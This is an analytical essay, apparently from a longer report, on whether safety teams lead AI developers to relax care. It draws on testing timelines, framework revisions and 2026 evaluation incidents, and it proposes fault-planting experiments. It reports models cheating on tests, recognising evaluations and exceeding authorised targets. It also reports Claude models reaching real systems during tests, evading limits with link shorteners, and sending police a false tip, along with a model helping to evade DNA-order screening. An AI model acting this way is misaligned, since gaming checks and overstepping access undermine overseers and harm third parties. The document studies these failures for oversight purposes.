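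Suppose safety teams had made colleagues relax at all these companies. If each of the twelve statements had a 30% chance of mentioning it, there would be about a 1% chance that none did. If each had a 10% chance, that figure would be 28%. These estimates are rough because they treat the statements as independent, although many of these people know each other and some signed more than one. The 10% assumption seems more realistic for people who seldom saw other teams' launch decisions, so the empty column is only weak evidence that nobody relaxed.

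## Launch records, incidents and a possible direct test

Few of the staff who have spoken publicly saw how product teams made launch decisions. Developers and outside testers do publish dates, test results and accounts of what went wrong. These records can show whether a company took more or less care at a given time, but they seldom show why.

### How long outsiders get to test a model

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators had six months to test GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester thought this was a time to be "more cautious, not less".

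The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, listed the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed by April 2026. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures may be wrong. The table gives a selection. Its last row comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks.

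| Model and release date | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months (inferred) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
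| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days, including its final report |

Testers had much longer with GPT-4 and GPT-4o than with most later models, but testing time has not fallen steadily since. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks within a year. SecureBio's more than doubled between April and November 2026, after the summer's security incidents. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, and no testing period in the table after GPT-4o's was that long.

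Anthropic, which is well known for its safety work, gave outsiders some of the shortest testing periods on the list. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long. We would expect this pattern if moral licensing occurs. But the list leaves out every developer that never disclosed a testing period, including any that gave outsiders no time.

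The number of days testers get is also a rough measure of their access. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now get days instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single, capped connection to the model. Companies give this access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side", as former METR researcher Lawrence Chan put it. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Published complaints may therefore understate the problem.

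SecureBio's latest test shows why a few extra days can matter. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier models had refused them all under the same conditions. With the filters on, every version refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request without the filters.

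The model's own refusals had weakened while the filters still worked, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the fault. Risk compensation could explain this if OpenAI's staff paid less attention to the refusals because they trusted the filters. The weakening could equally have been an accident of training, and SecureBio's summary does not give a cause.

### Other reasons for shorter testing

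Suppose a developer chooses how many weeks to test, t, so as to minimise

kt + L·exp(−rt)

Here k is the loss from a week's delay, L is the expected harm from faults that tests could find, and r is how quickly the tests find them. The best testing time, in weeks, is t = ln(rL/k)/r. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Change | Weeks of testing | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | k = 5, L = 100, r = 0.5 | 4.6 | 10 |
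| Competition | k rises to 10 | 3.2 | 20 |
| Better automated testing | r rises to 1 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Growing capability | L falls to 50 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Licensing | Managers act as if L were 50 | 3.2 | 20 |

A developer with a rival close behind loses more from each week of delay, so it stops testing earlier and leaves more faults in the product. Better automated testing shortens the tests even more but halves the remaining harm.

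Growing capability can also save time. If a model is obviously above a danger threshold, the developer can skip the tests for that threshold and go straight to adding safeguards, which leaves less to find in the remaining tests. But Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being evaluated, so as capability grows, a careful developer may need more time to learn the same amount.

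Competition and licensing produce the same results in the table. In both cases, the developer tests for 3.2 weeks and leaves an expected harm of 20. Only the managers' reasons differ, so even a complete record of testing times could not show whether competition or licensing was the cause.

Testing before release may also be getting worse as a measure of how careful a company is. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. The events of summer 2026 support that view.

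### Missing reports and revised frameworks

Companies have released some models without the usual safety report. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a technical safety report. When a report is missing, outsiders lose one of the few ways to find out whether the company ran the tests, though its absence doesn't prove that the company skipped them.

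Developers have also loosened parts of their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The revision also allowed OpenAI to release a riskier model if a rival had already released one. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite replaced a policy that had promised a pause if protections were not ready. In September 2025, however, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its framework covers.

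In its clause about rivals, OpenAI openly gives competition as a reason for taking more risk. Licensing could have made that clause easier to accept, since people who think their company is careful may trust it with more discretion, but the documents can be explained without licensing. A weaker promise may also make no difference to what the company does if it would never have kept the stronger one.

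### Incidents during Anthropic's tests

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests and stopped all of them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April.

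Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case involving OpenAI and Irregular, and quotes a source who said the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

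Each side may have assumed the other had closed the connection, much as a product team might assume a safety team will catch its mistakes. Ordinary miscommunication explains the incidents just as well, and neither company has said that anyone skipped a check because they were counting on the other side.

The best evidence of reliance on a safeguard comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In it, the company admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. In July it had observed that a test containing only fictional targets can seem low-risk. Believing that the environment was sealed, Anthropic ran models without their usual safeguards and mostly checked only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. This fits risk compensation, though the company may never have thought to watch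 more closely.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms. The warnings concerned flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which Anthropic trains its models. The reviewers were less careful in borderline decisions, where moral credentials should matter most. However, by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so overwork is a simpler explanation.

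The same document contains the strongest signs of tightening. In April, before anyone knew of the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. These steps are the opposite of crowding out, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the company had relaxed because of its safety record.

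Anthropic says this effort left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company took more care in the areas it targeted, but that care apparently did not spread to a related activity, just as BP improved its refineries but not its drilling. This counts against moral consistency. It doesn't show licensing either, because there is no sign that Anthropic monitored its evaluations more closely before April.

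### The false police tip

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The model had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which contained a police form. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data but did not mention submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police had marked the tip as spam but called the delay "unacceptable".

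Anthropic had made two large searches of its records in the meantime. The first covered cybersecurity tests, and the second covered transcripts of pre-release models, to find escapes from test environments and faulty configurations. Neither search covered a public model filling in a public form. People who had just reviewed 141,006 runs may have been falsely reassured that they had dealt with the problem, but the narrow scope of the searches is enough to explain the delay.

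Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, got around a fee or token, or used link-shortening services to evade a limit. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, but turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

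These incidents partly reflect the models' own behavior. In its September follow-up, Anthropic found recklessness in its models and a tendency to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. A count of incidents therefore depends on how models behave, how well staff contain them and how hard the company searches for incidents. Anthropic's count rose through the autumn largely because it continued to search.

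### A doubtful figure in a risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raises the separate question of whether a company with a good safety record judges its own doubtful results generously. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveats that this estimate was more likely too high than too low and that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

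The public wording understated both the speed-up and the company's doubts about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

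An earlier review had a similar outcome. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that the danger was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer.

Both reports erred towards reassurance, as we would expect if moral credentials were at work. But people influenced by such credentials should see nothing wrong, and somebody at Anthropic had written the doubts into the private version. A company addressing the public, rivals and regulators has ordinary reasons to prefer the lower number. The August report also included an embarrassing admission that Anthropic's classifiers had an eleven-month gap the company had not noticed earlier (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anyone who had relied on those classifiers overestimated the company's protection, whether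 or not they felt licensed.

Anthropic let METR's staff work at the company for over eleven weeks and interview about fifteen people. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had not yet reached any conclusion when Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. This loss has drawn less notice but matters more here, because a researcher would need those figures to tell crowding out from licensing.

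### Comparing one company with another

Test scores may be a poor way to rank developers by how careful they are, because models from the same company can score very differently. Suppose an evaluator measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. One company's model cheats in 1% of runs and a rival's in 51%, while a third company's two models cheat in 8% and 63%.

The third company's models differ by 55 points, more than the 50 points between the first two companies. With results like these, a single model's score would be weak evidence of its developer's general level of care.

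Real scores can vary widely within one company, as OpenAI's have over time. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The incident was an embarrassing failure, but it led to the new test and apparently to a better model.

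An independent rating of safety investment seems the natural comparison for such scores. The nearest equivalent discussed earlier is the scoring of companies' White House commitments, in which OpenAI came first. OpenAI, which had the best disclosure in 2024, released the model with METR's highest cheating rate in 2026, and later one that never exceeded its target in OpenAI's own test. However, the rating covered what companies had published, not how carefully they trained or tested their models.

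Comparing companies could not test the claim even if the ratings were perfect. Suppose that on a scale of care from 0 to 100, a cautious company scores 60 with its safety team and would score 70 without it. A reckless rival with no safety team scores 40. The comparison would suggest that a safety team adds 20 points, although the cautious company's team removed 10. The error comes from using the rival's score in place of C(0), the cautious company's unobserved score without a safety team.

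### Planting faults in launch reviews

A company could test the claim directly by hiding known faults in the material that its reviewers check before a launch. It would tell a randomly chosen half of the reviewers that the product will go through another safeguard after their review, then compare how many faults each half finds. The difference would be an estimate of the effect of expecting another check.

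The number of faults needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faults that the two groups find. The figure 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the comparison group finds 80% and the other group 70%, n is about 290. A fall from 80% to 75% would need about 1,090 per group.

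A ten-point fall is worth detecting because it could offset half of the further safeguard's benefit. Suppose reviewers find 80% of faults without the safeguard, so 20% get through. If the safeguard catches half of the faults that reach it, 10% get through when reviewers still find 80%, but 15% get through when they find only 70%. The benefit would be fully offset if reviewers found only 60%, and about 80 faults per group would be enough to detect a fall that large.

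These numbers assume that the results for each fault are independent. If each reviewer checks ten faults, a careless reviewer may miss several, so the sample has to be larger. With a correlation of 0.1 between one reviewer's results, it grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 550 faults and 55 reviewers per group. Few launch teams are that large, so a company would probably have to run the test over many launches or with other companies.

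A test with two groups would show whether expecting a safeguard makes reviewers less careful, but not which mechanism was responsible. Using four groups could separate the main mechanisms.

| What reviewers learn | What fewer faults found would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | This is the comparison group |
| A further safeguard follows, and they still answer for what they miss | Risk compensation |
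| A further safeguard follows, and its team answers for what they miss | Moral hazard, if they find fewer than the second group |
| The safety team has just finished an admired project on another product | Licensing |

The last group matters most for the psychological version of the claim, because its reviewers have no practical reason to relax. It also tests whether one team's good work licenses another team to relax, which most laboratory experiments did not test.

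Anthropic already has suitable material in the 80 real training environments with known flaws that it collected for its research on cheating, and its reviewers already decide whether such flags are valid. If four reviewers from each of two groups assessed every environment, each group would make 320 judgements. Staff who recognised an environment from earlier work would have to sit out. Companies have also accepted similar outside exercises. Bot Mutiny mentions one in which METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in its monitoring of internal agents.

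For the experiment to work, the planted faults must be rare enough to seem normal. If one item in ten contains a fault, each group needs 2,900 items to include 290 faults. The company should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything will find every fault. Someone outside the review has to keep a list of the faults and remove them before release. Anything the company tells reviewers about a further safeguard should be true, both for ethical reasons and because staff who catch it lying once will stop believing the instructions.

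### Before and after an audit

An experiment on reviewers leaves out executives, who decide when to launch. Researchers could use new outside audits to study the whole company. Six developers have agreed to engage auditors by the end of December 2026, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Researchers could measure how carefully a company works before and after each audit begins, both in work the auditor examines and in work it doesn't.

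Unaudited work is the real test of the claim. Suppose reviewers of unaudited products find 80% of planted faults before the audit and 74% afterwards. Over the same period, the figure falls from 80% to 78% at a developer whose audit has not begun, perhaps because models have become harder to check. The audit's estimated effect on unaudited work is the difference between the two changes, −6 − (−2) = −4 percentage points. If care in audited work had risen at the same time, the company might still be safer overall.

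Detecting an effect that small would take about 3,400 planted faults in each of the four cells, because the errors of four measurements add up. Detecting a ten-point effect would take about 560 per cell. Companies would therefore have to plant faults routinely.

Planted faults would avoid a serious problem with incident counts. Auditors look for incidents, so the number a company reports should rise after an audit begins, even if nobody has become less careful. With planted faults, the researcher knows how many there were to find.

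The test would still cover few large developers, a weakness it shares with the Dodd-Frank study of risk officers. Developers that start audits early may be the most committed to safety, or may have just had an embarrassing incident after which they would have improved anyway. Companies may also fix problems shortly before an auditor arrives, which would make the "before" period look unusually good. The first auditors are due within weeks, which leaves little time to measure how those companies behave without them, though the Illinois law allows a full year.

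Researchers should also count launches. Trout distinguishes how much of an activity someone does, such as how many miles they drive, from how carefully they do it. If executives, reassured by the audit, approved twice as many products, twice as many faults would reach the public even if reviewers still found 80% of the faults in each product.
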